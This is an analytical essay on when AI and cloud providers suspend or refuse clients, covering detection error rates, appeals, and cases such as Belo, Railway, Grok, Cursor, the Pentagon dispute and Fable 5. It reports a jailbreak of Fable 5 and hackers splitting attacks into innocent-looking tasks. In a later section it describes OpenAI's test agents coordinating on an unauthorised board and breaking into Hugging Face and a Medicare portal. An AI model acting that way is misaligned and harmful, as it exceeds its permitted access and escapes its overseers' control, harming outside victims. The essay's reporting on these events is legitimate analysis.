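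Statisticians call this the base-rate problem, because the result depends heavily on how common the misconduct is. If 10,000 of the million accounts were malicious, the same detector would flag 9,500 of them and 990 honest accounts, so about 91% of its alarms would be right. A provider using equally accurate software for both tasks can therefore be good at removing mass-produced fake accounts but poor at finding the rare client who is planning an attack.

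Catching the five malicious accounts the provider missed would hardly improve the list. For half of the flagged accounts to be malicious, the provider would have to reduce its false flags to about one in 10,500 honest accounts. Or it could look for a second sign, as Goemans and colleagues propose. Suppose 80% of the malicious accounts on the list, but only 2% of the honest ones, also show a surge in computing. Requiring both signs would leave 76 malicious accounts and 20 honest ones, so almost four in five would be malicious.

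Looking for clients who both ask alarming questions and use a lot of computing works only if these two signs are largely independent among honest clients. A firm that tests other companies' security does both, so it will probably be flagged. This is a good reason to verify such firms in advance.

The provider could also have its staff review all 1,095 flagged accounts. At half an hour each, that would take one person about 14 weeks, which is manageable for a large company. Deciding whether to suspend the accounts during the review is harder.

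If a suspension costs an honest client $10,000, immediately suspending everyone on the list would cost honest clients about $10 million in total. If the malicious clients couldn't go elsewhere, this would be worthwhile only if it prevented more than about $105,000 of harm per malicious account. If 80% of the harm would happen anyway because clients moved elsewhere, the threshold would rise to about $526,000 of potential harm per malicious account. Immediate suspension could therefore be a reasonable response to a suspected attack on a power grid but a poor response to suspected spam.

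Providers make far more decisions when they filter individual requests than when they suspend accounts. If a million accounts each send 1,000 requests a day, a filter that wrongly blocks one honest request in a million will still make about 1,000 mistakes a day. But a blocked request usually delays a client by a few minutes, while a suspended account can stop a business from operating.

### Two mistaken suspensions

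On 18 April 2026 Anthropic suspended more than 60 Claude accounts at Belo, a Latin American company with an app for payments and currency exchange. Mint reports that Anthropic cited "a high volume of signals" that violated its usage policy, but did not say what the signals were or which rule was involved. Belo's chief technology officer, Pato Molina, complained on X that he could appeal only through a Google form. His staff had lost their conversation histories and the connections they had built between Claude and other software. Belo also had access to Google's Gemini, but switching to it would not have restored the lost histories or connections.

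Anthropic restored the accounts more than 15 hours after Molina's complaint spread. It said it had investigated the appeal and apologised for the inconvenience. Molina wrote that the suspension was apparently a false positive. 鉅亨網's *Claude封號造成生存危機 AI依賴症已成企業新型「致命陷阱」*, a Chinese-language account of the case, says Anthropic admitted a misjudgement, but Mint attributes that conclusion only to Molina. Anthropic doesn't appear to have explained what triggered the suspension, so outsiders can't tell whether a classifier wrongly flagged somebody's work or the company made some simpler error.

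A month later a compute provider made a mistake with wider effects. Railway runs other companies' software on its own machines and on machines it rents from Google Cloud and AWS. On 19 May Google Cloud suspended Railway's account. Khanduri and De Arkland (2026), writing for Railway in *Incident Report*, describe this as an automated action that affected many Google Cloud accounts, with no individual warning. They say the suspension was incorrect but don't say what Google was trying to catch, so it may have had nothing to do with misuse.

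| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 May, 22:10 | Railway's monitoring detects failures |
| 22:20 | Google suspends the account, by Railway's account, though this conflicts with the earlier alarm |
| 22:22 | Railway files an urgent ticket and contacts its account manager at Google |
| 22:29 | Google restores access to the account, but the machines remain stopped |
| 22:35 | Software on Railway's own machines and on AWS starts to become unreachable |
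| 23:54 | All the disks are ready again |
| 20 May, 01:38 | The network is working |
| 04:00 | Railway's main services are working, while some customers' software is still recovering |
| 07:58 | Railway declares the incident over |

Google reversed its decision within minutes, but Railway counted about eight hours of disruption. Restoring the account did not restart the machines, disks and network, which had to recover separately. Software on AWS and on Railway's own hardware also became unreachable, because the system that routed traffic depended on Google. InfoQ (2026) reports that Railway's customers couldn't retrieve their database backups during the outage. Khanduri and De Arkland accept responsibility for a design that let one supplier's action bring down everything.

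Railway could call someone at Google, and it got its account back seven minutes after filing a ticket. Belo relied on a form and a public complaint. A ten-person hotel-software firm could probably use the same form, but far fewer people would read its complaint.

### The reported bans in China

Some rules concern who the client is, which is especially hard to tell from the text of a request. Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused to serve Chinese-controlled companies, even those based outside China (RTÉ, *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*).

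On 24 September 2026 the Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网) reported that Anthropic had begun a new round of checks the week before and closed many Claude accounts belonging to AWS and Microsoft clients in Greater China. The article, *独家丨AWS、微软中国迎来「Claude封号潮」*, relies on unnamed sources, who said the cloud companies' Chinese sales staff had earlier got people in Africa and the Americas to help open accounts for clients. Leiphone also reported that some clients no longer intended to pay their bills and that the lost revenue might reach hundreds of millions of dollars.

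No second outlet appears to have confirmed these bans, but an earlier Financial Times investigation makes them more plausible. The newspaper found in July that Chinese companies were reaching Claude through foreign subsidiaries and Microsoft's cloud, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*. Anthropic replied that it worked with its partners to find and ban accounts that broke its rules. Inc. Russia describes another wave of bans from 1 October, with complaints from Russia and Hong Kong. Neither report shows what happened to AWS's and Microsoft's clients in September.

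If Leiphone's sources are right, the cloud company employees who knew the clients best were earning money by hiding the clients' identities. A cloud company's identity checks do little for a model maker when the cloud company's own staff arrange the false identities.

Leiphone also says Anthropic identified one account in Singapore because of a Sunday when Chinese offices were open to make up for a holiday. Presumably the account was unusually busy that day, but a start-up in Singapore with a Monday deadline might look similar.

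Anthropic has used other indirect signs, such as the time zone set on a user's computer. A July article on SoylentNews, a site that republishes technology news, says the company's coding tool secretly checked for proxies, which are servers that hide where a request comes from. The tool reportedly sent back the result by changing the format of a date and one punctuation mark. An Anthropic engineer called the check an experiment against unauthorised resellers and people copying the model. The company removed it the day after a user revealed it.

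Honest clients can show these signs too. 鉅亨網 reports complaints from people whose accounts Anthropic flagged because they used a company credit card shared with colleagues, or a virtual private network (VPN), which many firms use for security. One developer said a face scan had misjudged his age, and that he passed only after growing a beard.

Anthropic's identity checks can require an official photo ID and a picture of the customer, as Osawa described in *Anthropic's ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders*, but they don't always show whether a customer is breaking the rules. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reported that some users said they had lost their accounts after verifying themselves with a Chinese passport, while others could still use Claude. Anthropic's rule is about where a person is and who controls a company, and a genuine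 passport may not show either because it only establishes nationality.

### What appeals and ban figures can show

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. These figures, which *报告称 Claude 半年封杀 1140 万个账号，申诉后仅 4.2 万翻案* (ASI 启示录, 2026) takes from the company's transparency page, don't show how many bans were mistaken. Only 3.5% of the bans led to an appeal, so very different error rates could produce the same figures. The article concludes that appealing is almost pointless because about nine in ten appeals failed, but that doesn't follow from the figures. Nor can we infer that more than 99.6% of the bans were right because Anthropic reversed fewer than 0.4% of them.

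| | If 1% of bans were wrong | If 10% of bans were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong bans | 114,000 | 1,140,000 |
| Wrongly banned users who appeal | 42,000 (37%) | 114,000 (10%) |
| Their successful appeals | 42,000 (all) | 42,000 (37%) |
| Rejected appeals from users who broke the rules | 356,000 | 284,000 |
| Total appeals | 398,000 | 398,000 |

Both columns assume that Anthropic never reinstates a rule-breaker, which is optimistic. *Claude封号简史* (袁心玥, 2026), a Chinese history of the bans, describes guides to writing an English appeal letter that have circulated since 2024. People in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude use these guides, so a convincing letter is weak evidence that the writer obeyed the rules.

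The appeal process gives an honest user little information to respond to. In the October wave, the notice mentioned suspicious signals and let users either appeal or export their conversation history before deleting the account. ASI 启示录 quotes a developer who lost a paid account on 3 October. Anthropic rejected the appeal with a general reference to its usage policy, and then said its decision was final. This is the developer's version, and it may be incomplete. A provider also has a reason to be vague, because a fraudster who learns which signal exposed him can avoid it next time. But an honest firm can't disprove an accusation without knowing what it is. An independent reviewer could check the evidence without publishing the signal.

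Even what counts as a mistake is unclear. 袁心玥 describes a user in mainland China who kept an account for more than a year, worried that Anthropic would notice the location, then lost it because the company thought the user was under 18. The age judgment was apparently wrong, but the rules didn't allow the account anyway because of the user's location.

The total number of bans is a poor measure of how many dangerous clients Anthropic stopped, because it counts accounts and one operation may hold thousands of them. Counts of reports have a similar weakness. ASI 启示录 says Anthropic sent child-protection organisations more than 15,000 reports in the half-year. The company had earlier reported 859 images in the year to March 2025. It has since gained users and added a new classifier, so the increase could reflect more abuse, better detection or more customers.

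Anthropic often seems to catch rule-breakers late. According to 袁心玥, its share prospectus attributes about 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 to customers it later found to have broken its usage policy or commercial terms. On revenue of about $33 billion, that is $1.65 billion to $2.31 billion. These customers had paid for a lot of service before Anthropic identified them, and the figure leaves out any it never identified. The figure doesn't show that these customers were dangerous, since a company can break the terms simply because of who owns it.

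The rate of wrong bans would be fairly simple to measure. If independent reviewers examined 1,000 bans chosen at random and found 50 mistakes, the true error rate would probably lie between about 3.5% and 6.5%. They would need to report the rate for paying businesses separately, because millions of throwaway accounts could hide a high error rate among firms like Belo.

Random checks are a poor way to find the malicious accounts a provider has missed. If a provider had missed 100 malicious accounts in a million, a random sample of 1,000 would probably contain none of them. Testers would instead have to open their own accounts, imitate a fraudster or an attacker, and record how long the provider took to notice.

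## Whose interests providers have served when they cut clients off

Individual cases can give a rough idea of whom a provider was protecting when it refused a client, which counts of bans can't, because outsiders can see who stood to gain even if they don't know what the managers were thinking. Since the summer of 2025, providers have cut off hackers and part of an army. They have also acted against firms mainly because they belonged to a competitor. In the two largest disputes, the pressure came from the US government.

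### Clients who harmed outsiders

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military surveillance unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The unit kept much of this material in the Netherlands. The people on the calls had no contract with Microsoft. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had disabled some of the storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

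Smith said that Microsoft had not read the ministry's files, because it promises its clients privacy. Its reviewers looked at billing records, internal documents and messages instead, and found support for parts of the Guardian's account. In May 2025 the company had said that an earlier review found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. Smith thanked the newspaper. Microsoft, one of the largest compute providers in the world, had needed journalists to tell it what a client was doing, because their sources had information it could not get without breaking its privacy promise.

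The refusal may not have changed much for the people under surveillance. According to the Guardian, the unit moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, and intelligence sources said it planned to use AWS. Microsoft also kept the ministry as a client for other work, including cybersecurity. Some Microsoft employees had protested for months, at one point inside Smith's office, and the company fired several of them. Pressure from staff and the risk to its reputation pushed Microsoft to protect people who were not its customers, but it acted only after others had exposed the client.

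Providers have moved faster against hackers. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed the Chinese state-backed group, which it calls GTG-1002, that had disguised its attacks as small, innocent-looking tasks. Over the next ten days Anthropic banned the group's accounts as it found them, warned the organisations under attack and told the authorities. In a report on 13 November it said the group had attacked about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a few. It estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work.

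The bans came too late for those few. Anthropic also banned a criminal's accounts, but only after the criminal had used Claude earlier that year to help steal data from at least 17 organisations, including some in healthcare and the emergency services. There is no public evidence of where either client went next, but a state-backed group could presumably open new accounts or switch to an open-weight model.

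These bans protected outsiders and cost Anthropic very little. Its most expensive individual plan was $200 a month, so even 50 such accounts would have brought in only $120,000 a year, and a reputation as the tool spies prefer would have cost far more. Publishing the reports also earned the company some credit for vigilance. Some security researchers complained that the November report left out the technical traces other companies would need to look for the same attackers. Those traces would have helped outsiders more than the report's account of the attack did.

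### Images that xAI kept making

A provider may serve a hacker without noticing him, but xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, couldn't say it hadn't noticed what its model Grok was doing in the winter of 2025–26. In late December, users of X, the social network that xAI owned, began replying to photographs of women and asking Grok to show the women in bikinis or less. Grok posted the results in public.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had earlier sued, examined a sample of 20,000 images from this period and estimated that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

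X said it removed illegal material and permanently suspended the accounts responsible, but the feature kept running. On 9 January xAI limited image requests in replies on X to paying subscribers, so users could still get such pictures by paying. The British prime minister's office complained that this turned making unlawful images into a premium service. On 14 January X said it would stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes, for subscribers as well. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and California had opened investigations.

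The usual difficulties of enforcement don't explain the delay. xAI could read every request and see every picture. It could have switched off one function for everybody on the first day, without working out which accounts were dangerous. Many of the women used X themselves, but this gave them little protection because the company loses almost nothing when a free user leaves.

None of the companies that X and xAI relied on stepped in. xAI ran Grok largely in its own data centres, so no cloud company could easily have cut it off. Apple and Google could have removed X and Grok from their app stores, as three US senators asked them to on 9 January, but left both in place.

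### Clients who belonged to a competitor

In mid-August 2026 SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor, a popular tool for writing software. On 28 August OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to Cursor. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* proposed to end access on 12 November, giving 76 days' notice, the most the contract allowed. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms. After Elon Musk bought Twitter, it had broken a contract with OpenAI, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had broken OpenAI's terms. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) explains that Musk's admission concerned distillation, which means training one model on another's answers.

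The cut-off never took place. On 12 November OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new end date, as Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports. On 2 December the companies announced a new agreement. According to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), Cursor, now called Grok Build, will offer OpenAI's whole GPT-6 family, including the Astra model. The agreement also includes stronger protections on the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs. Neither company has disclosed the financial terms.

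Cursor could have managed without OpenAI. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said that OpenAI's models accounted for about 5% of user traffic, according to Business Today's *OpenAI vs Elon Musk* (2026). Within hours of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic publicly promised more computing power for Claude on Cursor, so that traffic was almost certain to move to a competitor.

OpenAI had grounds for distrust, but the breach it could prove had harmed OpenAI itself, and 11 weeks' notice suggests that it didn't expect Cursor's users to hurt anybody in the meantime. Its safety argument was stronger for future models, which it said it would withhold at once because Astra needed closer control. The new protections may have met that concern, but outsiders can't check without seeing them. Clubic also repeats unconfirmed guesses from the news site TechCrunch, such as that OpenAI wanted the revenue before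 selling shares to the public, or that SpaceX hoped to rent it data centres.

Anthropic had done something similar a year earlier, with much less notice. In June 2025 it gave Windsurf, another coding tool, less than five days' warning before withdrawing most of its direct access to Claude. News reports at the time said that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI, and no one claimed that Windsurf's programmers were dangerous. Windsurf found some capacity through other companies that hosted Claude. OpenAI's purchase then fell through, a different company bought Windsurf in July, and direct access to Claude returned.

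Anthropic's refusal to serve Chinese-controlled firms is harder to classify. The rule, announced in September 2025, covers any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by people or companies in a country where Anthropic does not offer its services. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force Chinese-controlled companies to hand data to the intelligence services, and that these companies could use Claude to help China's army or train competing models. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

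Giving up that much money is some evidence of a sincere concern about security, but a company that expected to lose even more to copies of its model would make the same choice. The rule depends on who owns a client, regardless of what the client does, so it excludes a Chinese-owned toy shop in Singapore as well as a military contractor. The excluded firms had other models available, including those of Alibaba and DeepSeek. Some also kept using Claude through foreign subsidiaries and disguised accounts, if the later reports are right.

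The Chinese rule probably served both Anthropic and the US government, and may also have made the public safer. There is much less reason to think that OpenAI's threat to Cursor or Anthropic's treatment of Windsurf protected anyone outside OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic's two limits

Governments are also clients, and a usage policy may restrict what they do. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The department later demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Most of the people these limits would protect are not Anthropic's clients.

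On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would label the company a supply-chain risk. Mishcon de Reya, a London law firm, notes that this label is normally for foreign adversaries and that reportedly no American company had publicly received it before.

Hegseth first announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Enforcing that could have cut Anthropic off from Amazon and Google, which are both military contractors and rent it most of its computing power. The formal order only barred Claude from his department's systems and from contractors' work for the department, and the large cloud companies went on selling Claude to everybody else.

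OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department on the night of 27 February. The company accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said the contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, largely by referring to existing law and policy. Critics thought this left the department too much discretion. A few days later OpenAI added explicit wording against surveilling Americans, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

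The Pentagon found another supplier within hours. But the dispute may still have affected the terms, because without it few people would have read OpenAI's contract closely enough to object. Anthropic also benefited, as its chatbot became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store the next day.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes. It won in San Francisco, where a federal judge ruled on 27 August that the first statute, part of the law on military purchasing, applies only where an "adversary" might compromise a system. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the judge also found the label an unconstitutional attempt to punish Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy.

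On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2 to 1 against Anthropic, upholding the Department of War's order under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the statute covers interference by "any person", so the supplier need not be hostile. The court also found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements. It agreed that the department had skipped the procedure required before such an order, but held that this made no difference to the outcome.

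The court relied partly on two incidents. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would violate its terms. The judges thought the department could reasonably fear that a model might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people could die as a result.

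Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would agree to rehear the case.

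An army has a fair reason to avoid software that might refuse an order in the middle of an operation, but the department could have dealt with that by choosing another supplier, as it did. The label also makes Anthropic's products a risk for private contractors, who may have to certify that they don't use them in Pentagon work. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) warns that officials could now use the same power against other American suppliers whose limits get in the government's way. If the ruling stands, a provider that keeps a limit to protect outsiders will risk losing business from private contractors as well as the government contract.

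### How officials took Fable 5 off the market

In June 2026 the government went further and made a provider cut off clients it wanted to keep. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. It was the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with extra safeguards against hacking. Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way around those safeguards, and told Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), two days after the release Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the flaw on a call with the White House about something else. Officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day.

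In Kraakman's terms, Amazon was acting as a whistleblower. Its interest is hard to determine. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and earned money by hosting Claude, but it also made competing models and had its own systems to protect. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials.

On 12 June, at about 1 p.m. in Washington, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to a source at the company who spoke to Axios. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was simple and that other models could do the same things. The company says it received a formal order at 5:21 p.m. (quoted in Willison, 2026). The order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required government approval before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either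 model in the United States or elsewhere. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m.

According to Business Recorder, White House adviser David Sacks wrote that officials had issued the order "reluctantly" after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model.

Ordinary clients lost the service less than five hours after a letter that none of them had seen. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes that Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. Our hotel-software firm could have switched to Opus that Friday evening if someone was still at work.

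The order's legal basis was weak. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs an export licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, although its order covered foreigners from all countries. The department also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

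Neither provision settles whether answering someone's question counts as exporting the model. Under the rules, giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if the technology is "released" to that person, and a user of Fable never sees its parameters or code. The Commerce Department could reply that a foreign company might copy the model by distillation. But the rules already exclude compiled software from this kind of control, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

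If a private letter can already restrict remote access, much of the bill that the House of Representatives passed in January is unnecessary.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export bureau, told Congress in July that no other agency had to approve the letter. S&P Global (2026) reports that he denied acting on a phone call and said the government had made its own assessment of the risks. He added that AI companies now knew the bureau had ways to limit models if they ignored the voluntary process. Under that process, developers can show a new model to the government up to 30 days before release. A company that can lose its best product in an afternoon will probably feel pressure to take part.

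The department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on rules for its present and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. Anthropic's published policies had previously promised mainly to report child sexual abuse material to the authorities, so the deal widened what the government can expect to learn about clients.

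The shutdown probably did not make outsiders much safer. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who told Axios that the researchers had found flaws by asking questions an ordinary defender would ask. In her view, the shutdown took a useful tool away from the people who repair software. Officials thought no other model matched Fable, and they may have had evidence they could not publish. But the letter gave Anthropic no details of the threat, so the company could not fix the model or correct any mistake the government had made.

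Providers have also restricted access at officials' request, without a formal order. Some weeks before the Fable dispute, officials asked Anthropic to end a foreign telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and a source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic quickly complied. Other news reports named the client as SK Telecom of South Korea, which denied any link with China. In June, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model to approved partners, also at the government's request. These requests may have been sensible, but they are still the kind of informal pressure that Broughel objected to in Operation Choke Point.

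### Break-ins by OpenAI's own agents

A provider's treatment of outsiders is easier to judge when its own software does the harm, because it has no client to blame or contract to protect. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably carried it out.

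METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later found that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI found out after the victim did, even though it could in principle record everything the agents did. As their developer, host and only client, it had better access to their activity than any API provider has to a customer's business.

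OpenAI then moved to contain the agents, let METR investigate, and slowed the development of Astra, its most important product. This was expensive, but OpenAI hopes to sell agents to banks and hospitals, so it also had to show that it could control them. On 28 August, 39 days after tracing the break-in, OpenAI told SpaceX that it could not trust SpaceX to use its models properly.

OpenAI was slower to report a second incident. It learned in August that its agents had gained access to a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older and disabled people, and reported this on 10 September, between ten days and almost six weeks later. OpenAI may have spent some of that time finding out what had happened. But people enrolled in Medicare cannot protect themselves against an intrusion they haven't heard about, and Medicare cannot suspend OpenAI under a usage policy,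 as a provider can suspend a client.

If a client's agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI could have closed the client's account that day. Nobody could do the same to OpenAI, which decided for itself what to pause and for how long.

### What the cases have in common

The times below run from the event that prompted each decision, such as a news article or an official letter.

| Case | Who stood to gain | How fast | Where the client went |
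|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and the Israeli unit | Palestinians under surveillance | 50 days | Reportedly moved its data before the cut-off |
| GTG-1002 | The group's targets | About ten days | Unknown |
| Grok's images | xAI and the users who wanted them | Over two weeks before a general block | No need to move |
| OpenAI and Cursor | OpenAI | 76 days' notice, never carried out | Stayed, with Claude also on offer |
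| Anthropic and Windsurf | Anthropic | Under five days | Other hosts of Claude |
| Chinese-controlled firms | Anthropic and the US government, perhaps the public | At once, on paper | Chinese models or disguised accounts |
| Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon | Outsiders from the limits, the government from the label | Replacement the same day | OpenAI |
| Fable 5 | The US government, perhaps targets of hacking | Under five hours after the letter | Other models, including Anthropic's |

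Providers acted quickly when a government threatened penalties or when the client brought in little money. Microsoft's client was a government and the victims were far away, and it took a front-page investigation and seven weeks for the company to act. xAI kept its image feature until regulators in several countries got involved. This is roughly what one would expect from the earlier example of the client worth $2 million.

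Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon doesn't fit that example well. The company risked far more than a $200 million contract to keep two limits that mainly protect people outside the contract, and the government responded by trying to make its loss larger. Anthropic's managers and staff may have cared about those limits, or they may have thought the company would lose employees and customers if it gave in. The dispute is the best evidence here that a provider will sometimes accept a serious loss to protect people who aren't its clients.

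Whether clients could find a substitute matters as much as why providers refused them, and none of these clients is known to have gone without a usable one. Refusal delayed some clients and embarrassed others, but the Pentagon got its models and Chinese firms still had several to choose from.

These cases are a poor guide to how often providers act for each reason. There are fewer than a dozen, while Anthropic alone has banned millions of accounts. A cut-off usually becomes news because the client is famous, a journalist or court learns of it, or the provider wants it known, so bans of unknown fraudsters rarely make the news.

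Uneven news coverage can greatly exaggerate how often providers act out of self-interest. Suppose providers cut off 1,000 businesses to protect outsiders and 100 to hurt a competitor. If newspapers report 1% of the first group and 20% of the second, readers will hear of 10 cases of protection and 20 of self-interest. Two-thirds of the reported cases would then involve self-interest, compared with about 9% of all cutoffs.

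Other omissions make the providers look better than they are. Companies publish reports about hackers they caught, but have no reason to list profitable clients they had doubts about and kept. A woman whose picture Grok altered in public could see which model had done it, but a defrauded pensioner usually can't tell which model was used, so the provider's failure to stop the fraud will not appear in a collection of cases like this one.

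Government requests are probably the most hidden. The public learned about the Fable letter because Anthropic announced it and switched off a widely used product. If Lutnick had named one small client instead, and Anthropic had quietly complied, the public would have had little to notice. Technology companies already publish counts of government demands for their users' data. Similar counts of official requests to refuse or limit a client, with the legal basis for each, would show how often providers enforce a government's wishes while citing their own policies.
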